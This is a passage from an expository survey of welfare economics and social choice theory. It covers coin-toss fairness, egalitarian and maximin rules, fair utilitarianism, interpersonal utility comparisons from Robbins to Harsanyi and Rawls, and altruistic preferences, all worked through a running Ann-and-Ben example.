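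In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) answer that Ann and Ben no longer have equal claims once Ann has won a fair toss. In their example, a planner has one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of two people, and two units of money. Each person values a first unit of money at 2 and a second at 1. The planner maximizes the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7.

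Suppose the first person wins the health. The original plan now gives a product of utilities of 12 × 2 = 24, but giving the loser both units of money would raise it to 10 × 3 = 30. A planner who maximised the product at this point would abandon the plan. To keep to it, the planner has to score the remaining choices by u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which gives 172 for the plan and 156 for giving the loser both units. The extra terms give more weight to the winner's utility because the loser would have done better if the coin had landed the other way.

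This stops the endless tossing, but it makes people's weights depend on the past. Epstein and Segal leave open when that past begins. If Ben's bad luck at birth counts as a toss he has already lost, the planner may owe him more than an even chance now.

John Broome keeps the independence axiom and changes the description of the results. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome holds that fairness requires treating equal claims equally. A lottery partly does this by giving equal chances. Withholding the good from everyone does it completely but wastes the good, so fairness must be weighed against the benefit. Piller describes children who cannot agree on a family outing and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win a draw. On Broome's theory, they are right that staying at home would be fairer, even if the outing matters more.

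Going without after a fair draw is then a different outcome from being passed over. If being passed over lowers Ben's utility by 0.1, handing the good to Ann gives a total of 0.9, so a planner who adds utilities prefers the toss. The argument from independence no longer applies, because the outcomes of the toss now include the fairness of the procedure. But Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, notes that an independence axiom places little constraint on choices when outcomes include their own history. If the descriptions are detailed enough, almost any pattern of choices can satisfy it.

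Fleurbaey doubts that the coin toss has any value in itself. He imagines a machine that selects the winner and has the winner's name written on it. An impartial planner who can read the name does not care whether it is Ann's or Ben's, so it should make no difference if the name is unreadable. A coin whose fall depends only on how someone throws it is such a machine, so the toss merely creates the illusion that both people can win. Anyone who thinks the planner owes Ben a chance, whether or not he wins, will reject the step from the readable name to the unreadable one.

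Fleurbaey accepts that a coin toss can prevent favouritism, such as choosing Ann because she is the niece of the king's butler. Epstein and Segal quote a judge who made a similar point at the trial of Holmes, a sailor who had helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat in 1841. The judge said the victims should have been chosen by lot, to guard against "partiality and oppression". This is a good reason to use lotteries, but it concerns how far we can trust whoever decides, so a planner who adds utilities can accept it.

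### Equal prospects and equal results

Equality can concern people's prospects before a lottery is drawn or their results afterwards. Fleurbaey distinguishes the two with three gambles, shown here with Ann's utility first and Ben's second.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the good | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| One of them gets it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both get one or neither does | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

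All three have an expected total of 1. Someone who cares only about equal prospects finds the last two equally good and the first worse. Someone who cares only about equal results finds the first two equally good and the last better, because only the last always leaves Ann and Ben equal.

Fleurbaey intuitively ranks the last gamble best and the first worst, which conflicts with two of Harsanyi's assumptions. Ranking the toss for one good above handing it to Ann violates independence. Ranking "both or neither" above that toss violates Pareto indifference, since Ann and Ben each have an even chance of getting a good in both cases. Mongin and Pivato describe a rule by Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler that can produce this ranking. The rule scores each gamble with several sets of weights on the combinations of person and coin result, and keeps the lowest score. With one choice of weights, the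 three gambles score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

The case for equal results is less clear when lives are at stake. If 1 means survival and 0 means death, "both or neither" means an even chance that both people die, and many people would rather have one person certainly die. Fleurbaey suspects this preference rests on an illusion. A one-in-a-hundred chance that a hundred people all gain ten dollars seems fairer than a certain gain for one of them, and by symmetry the same should hold for losses.

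Avoiding catastrophes also conflicts with sharing risks. Suppose Ann and Ben each face a separate even chance of death. The chances of zero, one and two deaths are then 25, 50 and 25 percent. Moving from one certain death to these separate risks changes the three probabilities by the same amounts as moving from the separate risks to an even chance that both die or neither does. So if a planner assigns a value to each number of deaths, maximizes the expected value and prefers the separate risks to one certain death, the planner must also prefer the even chance of "both or neither" to the separate risks. Fleurbaey credits this result to Keeney.

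### When equality opposes a gamble that everyone prefers

A planner who cares about equal results can go against a preference that everyone shares. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, each gamble has two results, a fair coin decides between them, and the planner ranks results by the sum of the square roots of Ann's and Ben's utilities.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility for each | Sum of square roots |
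|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gamble | 9, 81 | 81, 9 | 45 | 12 |
| Narrow gamble | 25, 64 | 64, 25 | 44.5 | 13 |

Ann and Ben both prefer the wide gamble, but the planner prefers the narrow one whichever way the coin lands. The LessWrong argument against giving an AI a separate term for equality, mentioned earlier with Harsanyi's theorem, relies on conflicts like this.

The argument applies to a planner who satisfies the VNM axioms. A planner who instead takes the square roots of people's expected utilities chooses the wide gamble, which scores 13.42 against 13.34. This planner never goes against a unanimous preference, but violates independence, as in Diamond's case. Someone who wants a term for equality can therefore keep either independence or unanimity over gambles, but not both.

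The conflict also need not arise when there is no risk. The sum of square roots rises whenever anyone's utility rises, so when outcomes are certain, it never favours one that is worse for everybody. Some other equality terms do favour such outcomes. For example, an AI that maximized total utility minus twice the gap between Ann's and Ben's utilities would give each of them 0.3, for a score of 0.6, rather than give one of them 0.4 and the other 0.8, for a score of 0.4.

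Fleurbaey defends overriding the shared preference for the wide gamble. An observer who cared about equality and knew how the coin would land would choose the narrow gamble either way. The planner can predict this choice without knowing who wins, so the planner should follow it. Fleurbaey would respect unanimous preferences over gambles when everybody is certain to end up equally well off, because the planner then has no such prediction to rely on.

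The resulting rule replaces each outcome with the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it, then takes the expected value. With square roots, the wide gamble is as good as 36 for each person and the narrow one as good as 42.25. But Ann and Ben both prefer the wide gamble, even knowing that it will leave one of them with 9. By choosing the narrow gamble, the planner would lower both of their expected utilities to get a more equal outcome, which neither of them considers worth the loss.

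### Three ways of favouring whoever has less

Maximin ranks options by the lowest utility that anyone gets. For Ann and Ben, the lowest utility is 0.63 under C, 0.3 under A, 0.2 under B, and 0 under D and E, so C wins. Leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on. It ranks D above E, because the better-off person gets 1 under D and 0.5 under E.

Both rules give absolute priority to whoever has least. They favour an option that gives everyone 0.631 over one that gives one person 0.63 and a million others 1. A less extreme rule adds up a concave function of each person's utility, such as the square root. A function is concave if each extra unit of utility raises it by no more than the unit before. Under this rule, large enough gains to the better-off can outweigh a small loss to the worst-off. C also wins under the sum of square roots, with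 1.587 against 1.548 for A and 1.447 for B.

Maximin and leximin require comparing people's utility levels, but a weighted sum does not. If we add 0.5 to all of Ben's utilities, the weighted sum ranks the options as before, but maximin chooses A instead of C. Sen observed that Diamond's objection also depends on comparing levels.

Adding the same constant to everyone's utilities never changes a maximin ranking, but it can change a ranking by the sum of square roots. If we add 1 to all of Ann's and Ben's utilities, A beats C by 2.554 to 2.553. The sum of square roots therefore needs a meaningful zero as well as comparable levels and units. Other concave functions can need even more, because their rankings may change when we multiply everyone's utilities by the same factor.

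### Leximin on a common range

One way to make people's utility levels comparable is to give everyone's utility the same range from worst outcome to best. Sprumont's relative egalitarian rule (2013) does this, then applies leximin instead of summing the utilities. Kurata and Nakamura call this rule relative leximin in *Collective decisions under uncertainty* (2025). They argue that utilities on this scale are a reasonable basis for comparison because they measure how satisfied each person is relative to their best possible outcome.

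Unlike relative utilitarianism, the rule chooses C in Ann and Ben's case whether or not D and E are on the list, even though the scales change. But it cannot correct for a range that doesn't reflect how much is at stake. In the kindergarten example, if the scales cover only the two available options, the lowest utilities tie at 0, so the rule compares the second-lowest and chooses x. Like relative utilitarianism, it favors the dying child only if the range covers more outcomes.

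### Fair utilitarianism

Fleurbaey and Zuber instead keep the weighted sum and put the concern for equality into the weights. Their rule, fair utilitarianism, uses the poverty-line scaling described earlier. If z is the poverty line and u′ is the rate at which a person's utility rises with income, the score is

u(Ann, x)/u′(Ann, z) + u(Ben, x)/u′(Ben, z).

The equal weight of a dollar at the poverty line follows from the Pareto condition and a requirement on transfers. Moving money from someone above the line to someone below it must not make things worse, provided that both stay on their own side of the line and no risk is involved. Suppose Ann is just below the line and Ben just above it. A dollar at the line must then count at least as much for Ann as for Ben. If they trade places, it must count at least as much for Ben as for Ann, so it must count equally for both.

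This derivation assumes that nobody likes taking risks. Fleurbaey and Zuber also show that if two people have different attitudes to risk, no rule that ranks gambles by expected social utility can satisfy both the Pareto condition and a stronger version of the requirement that covers every transfer from a richer person to a poorer one.

A second derivation requires that, when everyone faces the same risky income, replacing a member of the group with a more risk-averse person must not improve the situation, because the risk is a greater burden to that person. Fleurbaey and Zuber combine this with the Pareto condition and the assumption that there is some income such that, if everyone has it, adding another person to the group is neither good nor bad. They derive the same scaling, with that income replacing the poverty line, and the result now holds even if some people like risk.

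The choice of scale can greatly change how income is best divided. Suppose two people share 2,000 dollars. One is neutral about risk, with a utility equal to their income in dollars, and the other is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of their income. With a poverty line of 100 dollars, fair utilitarianism multiplies the cautious person's utility by 20, and the best division gives them 100 dollars and the other person 1,900. If both utilities are instead scaled to have the same range between incomes of 0 and 10,000 dollars, the cautious person gets all 2,000.

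Fair utilitarianism never leaves someone below the poverty line while another person is above it, if the planner can divide the money freely. It protects people less when money is very scarce. With only 80 dollars to share, for example, the cautious person gets everything. Because the rule is still a weighted sum, it gives no reason to toss a coin in Diamond's case. It also needs a resource that everyone values, such as money, so it can't set Ann's and Ben's weights from their utilities for A to E alone.

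### Taking the lowest of several weighted sums

Kurata and Nakamura's relative fair aggregation rules give a reason to toss the coin. They use utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but with a set of possible weightings instead of a single one. For each option or gamble, the planner calculates the weighted sum of expected utilities under every weighting in the set and keeps the lowest sum. This puts more weight on whoever is doing worse.

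Suppose Ann's share of the weight can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. The rule scores each option by its lowest weighted sum, so giving her the indivisible good scores 0.25. Tossing a coin for the good scores 0.5 whatever her share, so the planner prefers the toss. But a coin toss that gives both people a good or gives neither one also scores 0.5, because the score depends only on each person's prospects. The rule always respects unanimous preferences between gambles, but it can violate independence unless the set of possible weights contains only one.

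Besides the Pareto condition and some technical requirements, the derivation uses three main conditions:

- Adding an outcome that changes nobody's best or worst does not affect the ranking of the gambles already available.
- A fair coin toss between two outcomes is at least as good as one of them.
- If everyone has the same utility function, mixing two gambles with the same certain outcome, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.

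If the last condition holds even when people's utility functions differ, the set must contain a single weight, and the rule is relative utilitarianism with fixed weights that may be unequal. A stronger version of the condition on coin tosses, which covers every way of hedging between two outcomes, leads instead to maximin on the scale from 0 to 1, with a set that contains every possible weight.

The planner has to choose a size for the set between these extremes. If Ann's share can vary from 0.48 to 0.52, A's lowest score is 0.636 and C's is 0.63, so A wins. If it can vary from 0.47 to 0.53, A's lowest score falls to 0.629 and C wins.

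## Whether one person's utility can be measured against another's

Maximin requires knowing who is worse off, and a weighted sum requires knowing whose gain counts for more. Most of the rules so far make these comparisons by convention, for instance by scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1. If there are facts about how Ann's gains compare with Ben's, a convention could get them wrong. But many economists have held that there are no such facts, or none that anyone could discover.

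### The case for scepticism

The classic statement of the view that no test can compare different people's satisfaction is Robbins's *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Robbins was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, which says that an extra pound matters less to people the more they have, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. That argument requires comparing the satisfaction of rich and poor.

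If two observers disagree about whether Ann prefers bread to tea at today's prices, they can ask her or watch what she buys. But if they disagree about whether Ann gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than Ben gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because each may sincerely claim to get more. Blood tests wouldn't measure their satisfaction, and neither Ann nor Ben can look into the other's mind.

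Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We might find this hateful, but we could not refute it. Nor could we prove our own assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, which Robbins accepted only as a convenient convention.

If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten, they still predict exactly the same choices, so watching him for longer can't tell us which scale to use. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, assumed that utility is "not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics" and worked only with rankings. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes Arrow's complaint from 1951 that it seems to make no sense to add "a psychic magnitude" in one person's mind to another's. Manski also notes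 that by 1978 Arrow was willing to start from individual measures of satisfaction.

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, accepts that the evidence fits many incompatible comparisons but denies that this makes comparison impossible. List draws a parallel with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers of a language say and do, yet people still translate by relying on long-standing conventions. Similarly, we could assume a fixed connection between utility and something observable, for example that the same injury and the same screams indicate about the same pain in everyone. Or we could give certain states of affairs the same moral significance for everyone. Robbins also called such comparisons conventional, so he could accept much of this. List adds that there can be good reasons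 for a convention even if observation alone does not establish it.

### Plain cases and rough comparisons

Some comparisons seem too obvious to need a convention. Hardly anyone doubts that an hour of torture harms the victim more than it benefits a mildly amused spectator. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) begins with the claim that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the difference was greater than the improvement an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child's life. A sceptic who rejects these judgments because no test confirms them should also doubt that other people feel pain, since no test shows that directly either.

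The sceptic can reply that our confidence in these cases is moral. We are sure the torture should stop, and we express this as a claim about quantities of feeling. These cases don't settle whether the sceptic is right, but they show that a rule for group decisions can't treat all comparisons as equally acceptable.

Rough comparisons between people's utilities may be enough. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Amartya Sen's question of whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Sen proposed considering every set of weights that we cannot rule out, and ranking one option above another if it scores higher under all of them.

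Ann prefers A to E and Ben prefers E to A, so the Pareto condition cannot rank these two options. With both people's utilities scaled from 0 to 1, A has the higher weighted sum whenever Ann's utility counts more than a fifth as much as Ben's. We could be quite unsure how their utilities compare and still rank A above E. Choosing between A, B and C is much harder, because C wins only within a very narrow range of weights and no plain case lets us set the weights that precisely. Pivato argues that many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague, need only rough comparisons.

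Pivato also points out that people already compare different minds in their own lives. Someone who chooses an education, therapy or an addictive drug is choosing between future selves with different tastes, and someone who remembers being happier after leaving a job is comparing past selves. This is evidence that a change of tastes does not make comparison impossible. But it may not extend to comparisons between two people, who have no connection like the memory that links one person's earlier and later selves.

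### Satisfied preferences and felt experiences

The torture example is about experiences, but Ann's and Ben's utilities describe preferences, which can be satisfied without the person feeling anything. For example, Ann may want people to read her novel after her death. Robbins's argument was about satisfaction as a feeling, so it does not apply in the same way to how far someone has got what they want.

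List reports the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view that only preference satisfaction can be compared between people. On this view, everyone whose top preference is satisfied is at the same level, and everyone who gets their worst outcome is at the same lower level. This supports a scale from 0 to 1 for everybody, though such a scale does not distinguish mild wants from desperate ones. Hausman does not think utilitarians should add up preference satisfaction measured this way.

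Happiness may have a natural unit, the smallest increase a person can notice. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends comparing people's happiness in this unit in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Suppose Ann can notice 50 steps in happiness between her worst and best options, and Ben can notice 100. If their happiness rises in line with their utilities, Ben's utilities count twice as much as Ann's, and option B wins. An advantage of this unit is that it refers to something people feel. But it gives more weight to people who notice finer differences, and we would still need an argument that one noticeable step matters as much for Ann as for Ben.

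The measures sometimes give different answers about who is better off. Pivato compares a contented slave with a spoiled, self-pitying millionaire. The slave may feel happier, but the millionaire has more freedom and wealth, and many people would say the millionaire's life is better. People could therefore agree about how each of them feels and still disagree about who is better off.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks that sceptics have exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will try to work out which friend would enjoy it most, and may well be right. Harsanyi concedes that some cases may be insoluble. An outsider who sees nothing in an obscure kind of abstract art may have no way to tell whether its admirers really enjoy it or deceive themselves. But he thinks few moral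 or political decisions depend on such cases.

### An equal chance of being anyone

In 1953, Harsanyi proposed a thought experiment for making these comparisons impartially. An observer ranks the options as if they had an equal chance of being each person affected. The argument from here to average utility has four steps:

- The observer compares whole situations, such as being Ann when the group chooses A. Being Ann means having her tastes as well as her circumstances.
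- When imagining Ben's life, the observer adopts Ben's preferences. The observer's utilities for being Ben are therefore Ben's own utilities, perhaps shifted or stretched.
- The observer also has preferences between being Ann in one situation and being Ben in another. These put Ann's and Ben's utilities on a common scale.
- With n people, each option gives the observer a 1/n chance of being each of them. If the observer satisfies the VNM axioms, the value of the option is the average of everyone's utility on the common scale.

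For a fixed population, ranking options by average utility is the same as ranking them by the sum. The result depends on both the equal chances and the scales, which the third step has already fixed. If the observer finds it just as good to be Ann under E as Ben under D, and just as good to be Ann under A as Ben under B, then Ann's and Ben's scales have the same length. A wins with an average of 0.65, against 0.63 for C and 0.60 for B. If the first comparison still holds but the observer finds being Ann under A only as good as being Ben under E, then Ben's scale is twice as long as Ann's. B wins with 1.10, against 0.945 for C and 0.80 for A.

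In the thought experiment, comparing two people's utilities could therefore mean preferring to have one person's life rather than the other's. The observer can't favour anyone out of self-interest, but two impartial observers could still scale people's utilities differently.

### Where Rawls parts from Harsanyi

John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different conclusion. In Rawls's original position, people agree on the basic institutions of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their social position, talents or interests. Rawls argued that they would judge institutions by how well the worst-off person or group does under them. If levels are comparable on the scale from 0 to 1, C is best for Ann and Ben under this rule, whereas A is best for someone with an equal chance of being either of them.

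Harsanyi and Rawls disagree because Harsanyi's observer behind the veil treats every position as equally likely, while Rawls's people have no probabilities to use. Different attitudes to risk do not explain the disagreement, since VNM utilities already reflect how cautious people are about gambles.

Refusing to assign probabilities is not enough to reach Rawls's conclusion, however. He also has to argue for looking only at the worst result, because other rules are available. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists several rules for choosing without known probabilities. Harsanyi follows Laplace's principle, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Rawls follows Abraham Wald's maximin rule. Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst results. For Ann and Ben, it selects A if the best result gets more than about 47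 percent of the weight, and C otherwise.

Harsanyi attacked that step in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Suppose someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires taking a plane. Someone following maximin would take the dull job because the plane might crash, however unlikely that is. The example shows that maximin is a bad rule for everyday life, but it does not refute Rawls directly, because travellers know roughly how rarely planes crash, while people in the original position have no such information about who they will be.

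Another of Harsanyi's examples concerns Rawls's principle of justice. A society can use its spare resources to teach higher mathematics to a gifted person who longs to learn it, or to give someone with a severe intellectual disability training that might at most teach them to tie their shoelaces. The second person is worse off either way, so Rawls's principle requires the training, no matter how much more the mathematician would gain. Rawls accepted implications of this kind. He argued that sacrificing the worst-off for a larger total would treat them merely as a means. Harsanyi answered that denying someone resources to which they have no prior right does not use them as a means. He added that if it did, favouring a trivial need over an important one would also use the person with the important need as a means.

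Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals and that neither has made a technical mistake. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use them models autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. If so, decision theory cannot settle the dispute, because we have to decide which ideal the veil of ignorance should represent before we can say what people behind it would choose.

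Rawls's later work also avoids measuring utility. It identifies the worst-off by their share of "primary goods", such as income and opportunities, which are easier to observe than satisfaction. But as Pivato notes, citing Arrow, we then need an index that combines the different goods, and a reason to use the same index for people with very different aims in life.

### When people disagree about whose life is better

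The preferences in the third step of Harsanyi's argument, between being one person in one situation and another person in another, are now called extended preferences. Harsanyi thought that everyone's would agree if they knew enough. Ben's utility depends on his circumstances and on his psychological make-up, so we can write

u(Ben, x) = V(Ben's circumstances under x, Ben's make-up).

The function V represents the psychological laws that produce people's utilities, so it is the same for everybody. Arrow gave a similar account in 1978, but he treated V as a ranking that shows only who is better off, while Harsanyi treated it as a VNM utility function that also measures how much better off they are.

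People can have different extended preferences even if the same psychological laws govern everyone. Suppose Ann has an exciting career and Ben has a quiet life with close friends. Someone who values achievement and someone who values calm could agree on every fact about Ann and Ben, including how each feels, and yet the first might rather be Ann and the second Ben.

The philosopher Matthew Adler proposed that one life is at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences rank it at least as high. Greaves and Lederman object that this rule leaves almost all lives incomparable. If one rational and fully informed person thinks education is a curse, then under the rule a life with more education is not better than, or even as good as, an otherwise similar life with less. A single person who would rather be a slave than Queen Victoria prevents the rule from ranking her life above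 the slave's.

Other rules run into the same difficulty. Greaves and Lederman prove a version of Arrow's theorem for extended preferences. Unlike Arrow, they do not require every two lives to be comparable. Apart from a formality, their conditions are:

- If everyone would rather have life x than life y, then x is better.
- If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.
- How x compares with y depends only on people's preferences between those two lives.
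- The rule treats people alike. It may give Ann's preferences extra weight when comparing lives she herself could lead, as long as it does the same for everybody else.
- Across a large set of lives, people's preferences could rank any four in any order.

Every individual therefore has a veto over that set, meaning that if even one person prefers y to x, then x is not better than y. The first three conditions, together with the diversity of preferences, imply that there is a group whose shared preferences always prevail and whose members each have a veto. If the rule treats people alike, that group must include everyone. Replacing rankings with utilities does not help as long as the third condition stays, as Sen showed for Arrow's original theorem.

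Greaves and Lederman consider three responses to this problem. One is to deny that preferences could be so diverse, perhaps because the rule only has to handle the preferences people actually have. They consider this hopeless, since we would still need to know what the facts about well-being would be if people had different preferences. Another is to let "better" be non-transitive while still ruling out cycles. This may be coherent, but they think most people would give up the preference theory of well-being before accepting it. They recommend the third, which is to drop the independence condition and let preferences about other lives affect how x compares with y.

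A promising model is the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with people's own rankings. Suppose two people rank three lives x, y, z from best to worst, and a third person ranks them z, x, y. The ranking x, y, z disagrees with the third person about two pairs and with the others about none, a total of two. Every other ranking has a higher total, so the rule chooses x, y, z, and the third person has no veto. The rule would still need a version for utilities, because rankings do not show how much better one life is than another.

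Dropping independence also admits rules that score each life by its position in a person's ranking. Greaves and Lederman warn that these rules would make extended preferences pointless. If position in a ranking is a good basis for comparing people, we can use Ann's and Ben's ordinary preferences directly, much as relative utilitarianism uses their best and worst options. Greaves and Lederman also believe that the extended preference approach fails for reasons unrelated to aggregation.

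Even a successful rule would have to assign weights. As Greaves and Lederman note, Harsanyi's theorem applies here too, so under its conditions the final comparison of lives must use a weighted sum of people's extended utility functions. We would have to decide how much weight to give each person's view of how lives compare before we could find out how much Ann's gains count against Ben's.

### A common unit without a look inside

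Caradonna and Raines take a different route, one that does not require comparing feelings or asking who would rather be whom. As described earlier, they measure everyone's utility against a change that everybody welcomes. Such a change is a transfer that can come in any amount t, where transferring s and then t has the same effect as transferring s + t at once. It is a common unit if, wherever the transfer is possible, it raises everyone's utility by the same amount:

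u(person, x after a transfer of t) = u(person, x) + t.

Suppose each person has what economists call quasilinear utility, meaning the quantity of one good plus some function of the quantity of another. The function may differ from person to person, but one more unit of the first good raises each person's utility by exactly 1. Anyone can check how much of that good a person has received, and the amount can be defined without referring to preferences. The good therefore supplies a common unit for measuring utility, but using it makes one more unit count equally for a rich person and a poor one.

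Many sets of utility functions have no common unit. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households that consume two goods. They measure each household's utility in money, as the amount it would need at fixed prices to be as well off as it is. At one combination of goods, any small change satisfies

6 × (change for household 1) − 9 × (change for household 2) + 4 × (change for household 3) = 0.

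If some transfer raised all three utilities at the same rate, say 1, the left side would be 6 − 9 + 4 = 1, a contradiction. The three utilities therefore share no unit, even though all are amounts of money. If we take their logarithms instead, an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes serves as a common unit.

The choice of measure affects policy. Caradonna and Raines compare two tax changes that raise the same revenue, one of which raises the price of the first good and the other the price of the second. Adding up the money measures gives a smaller loss from taxing the second good (1.31 against 1.55), while adding up the logarithms gives a smaller loss from taxing the first (0.65 against 0.88). One of the three households has twice the income of the others, and the logarithms count a given percentage loss equally for all three.

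Once utilities share a unit, the only rule that meets Arrow's other conditions is to add up the utilities with equal weights. This result requires that the planner's ranking not change if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number or add a different constant to each person's. The planner must also satisfy strong Pareto and anonymity, and the ranking of x and y may depend only on people's utilities for x and y.

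To see why, suppose option x gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0.3, while option y gives Ann 0.6 and Ben 0.7. Both options add up to 1.3. If we subtract 0.6 from all of Ann's utilities and 0.3 from all of Ben's, x becomes (0.4, 0) and y becomes (0, 0.4). Swapping the two names now turns one option into the other, so they must be equally good. The same method works for any two options with equal sums, and the Pareto condition then ranks larger sums above smaller ones.

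Caradonna and Raines then apply the theorem to people who satisfy the VNM axioms and face lotteries over sums of money. Everyone prefers more money, so all agree on which prize is best and which is worst. Three rules that look quite different turn out to be plain sums in different units:

| Rule | Change that counts as one unit for everyone |
|---|---|
| Harsanyi's weighted sum | Any fixed shift of probability between prizes that everybody welcomes |
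| Relative utilitarianism | A fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best |
| Nash social welfare function | An equal percentage increase in everyone's expected gain over the worst prize |

The weights in Harsanyi's sum still depend on which shift the planner chooses. The Nash function adds up the logarithms of people's gains, so equal percentage increases in gains raise those logarithms by equal amounts. Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's preferences are varied enough, these units and combinations of them are the only ones possible.

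This result partly answers Weymark's objection that expected utility is only one of many ways to represent preferences with numbers. The squares of people's expected utilities, for instance, generally share no unit. The result also gives a planner grounds for adding utilities that even Robbins could accept, because Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their numbers measure feelings. For the same reason, we can't use it to determine whether Ann's gain really is larger than Ben's.

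It also leaves the choice of unit open, and for Ann and Ben this choice settles everything that was in dispute. A lottery that yields D with probability one third and E otherwise gives each of them an expected utility of one third, so a shift from this lottery to C raises both by about 0.30. With that shift as the unit, Ann and Ben have equal weights and A wins. With the unit used earlier, the shift from E to C, B won. For any positive weights, some shift between lotteries over the five options is welcome to both of them and yields exactly those weights. For example, a planner who wanted Ann to count ten times as much as Ben could choose a shift that raises Ben's utility ten times as much as hers.

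## Preferences about other people

Even with a common unit and equal weights, Ann's and Ben's wishes for their own lives may not count equally, because people also care how others fare. Suppose the table of five options shows only how well each option suits each person's own life. Call Ann's number a and Ben's b. If each also cares about the other's utility, we can't work out either utility first, because each depends on the other:

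U(Ann) = a + s·U(Ben)

U(Ben) = b + t·U(Ann).

Here s is how much Ann cares about Ben's utility, and t is how much he cares about hers. We have to solve the two equations together, which gives

U(Ann) = (a + s·b)/(1 − s·t)

U(Ben) = (b + t·a)/(1 − s·t).

Gary Becker proposed utilities of this kind in 1974. Bolle and Kritikos describe the simplest case, in which everybody knows everyone's outcomes and all the equations, so they can compute the solution.

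Some systems have no sensible solution. If two lovers care about nothing except each other's utility, with a weight of 1, any pair of equal numbers satisfies the equations. If Ann and Ben each put a weight of 2 on the other's utility, the equations have one solution, but in it anything that improves Ann's own life lowers her utility. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to study well-behaved systems. Linear equations like these are well behaved if the weights each person puts on others add up to less than 1.

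### Why the altruist's own wishes count for less

If we add the two utilities with equal weights, the total is proportional to (1 + t)·a + (1 + s)·b, so each person's concern for the other raises the weight of the other's wishes. Suppose Ben is selfish, so t is 0, and Ann puts a weight of 0.5 on his utility. The total is then proportional to a + 1.5b, which gives Ben's own wishes 60 percent of the weight and Ann's 40 percent.

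| Option | Ann's own life | Ann, with her concern for Ben | Ben | Total of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.15 | 0.3 | 1.45 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.70 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.945 | 0.63 | 1.575 |
| D | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| E | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Ann were selfish too, A would win by 1.30 to 1.20. Because she cares about Ben, the group chooses B, which she ranks fourth out of five even counting her concern for him. B still wins, by 1.50 to 1.30, if we rescale her new utilities to run from 0 to 1. Even by her altruistic preferences, Ann would do better to hide her concern for Ben.

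In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant objected that this rule punishes altruism. A perfectly selfish person gains the most from it, while altruists help that person and get nothing in return. If we think of the group as a coalition that people choose to join, those who cared about the others before joining get less for themselves than those who did not.

Another participant thought this was the correct result. An altruist is partly satisfied whenever the others do well, so a group that wants to satisfy preferences has less need to attend to the altruist's own wishes. Ignoring the altruist's concern for others would mean ignoring something they want. On this view, bad incentives are a practical problem that the group should handle through its strategy, without changing what it counts as people's preferences.

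But B does not seem to be what Ann asked for. She wanted Ben's wishes to count half as much as her own. Adding a and b already counts his wishes fully, and including her concern for him counts them one and a half times.

The effect is smaller when concern is more evenly spread. In an example from the same discussion, four siblings each put a weight of 0.1 on every other sibling's utility, and a fifth uses 0.2. If we solve for the five utilities and add them up, the more altruistic sibling's own wishes count about 8 percent less than anyone else's. One suggested repair is to let each sibling's concern cover only what the others want for themselves, but this only reduces the gap to about 7 percent.

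### Counting only personal preferences

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, considers a case with the same weights and calls the result multiple counting. Ng compares it with laws against neglecting children, which should make parents give a child's welfare as much weight as their own, but no more. Ng concludes that we should add up people's welfare, by which he means happiness, and leave out any further concern they have for others.

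Ng excludes concern for others that goes beyond a person's own happiness, but still counts the feelings that come from caring. Suppose one of two people must die, and only one of them has close relatives who would grieve. Ng thinks the relatives' suffering should count, and objects to a later proposal by Harsanyi to exclude all preferences about what others get. To show that people do have concern beyond their own happiness, Ng imagines a devil who makes you choose between two buttons. One gives you slightly more happiness and sends everyone else to hell, while the other gives everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget the choice at once, so guilt can't spoil your happiness. Most people would still give up the small gain.

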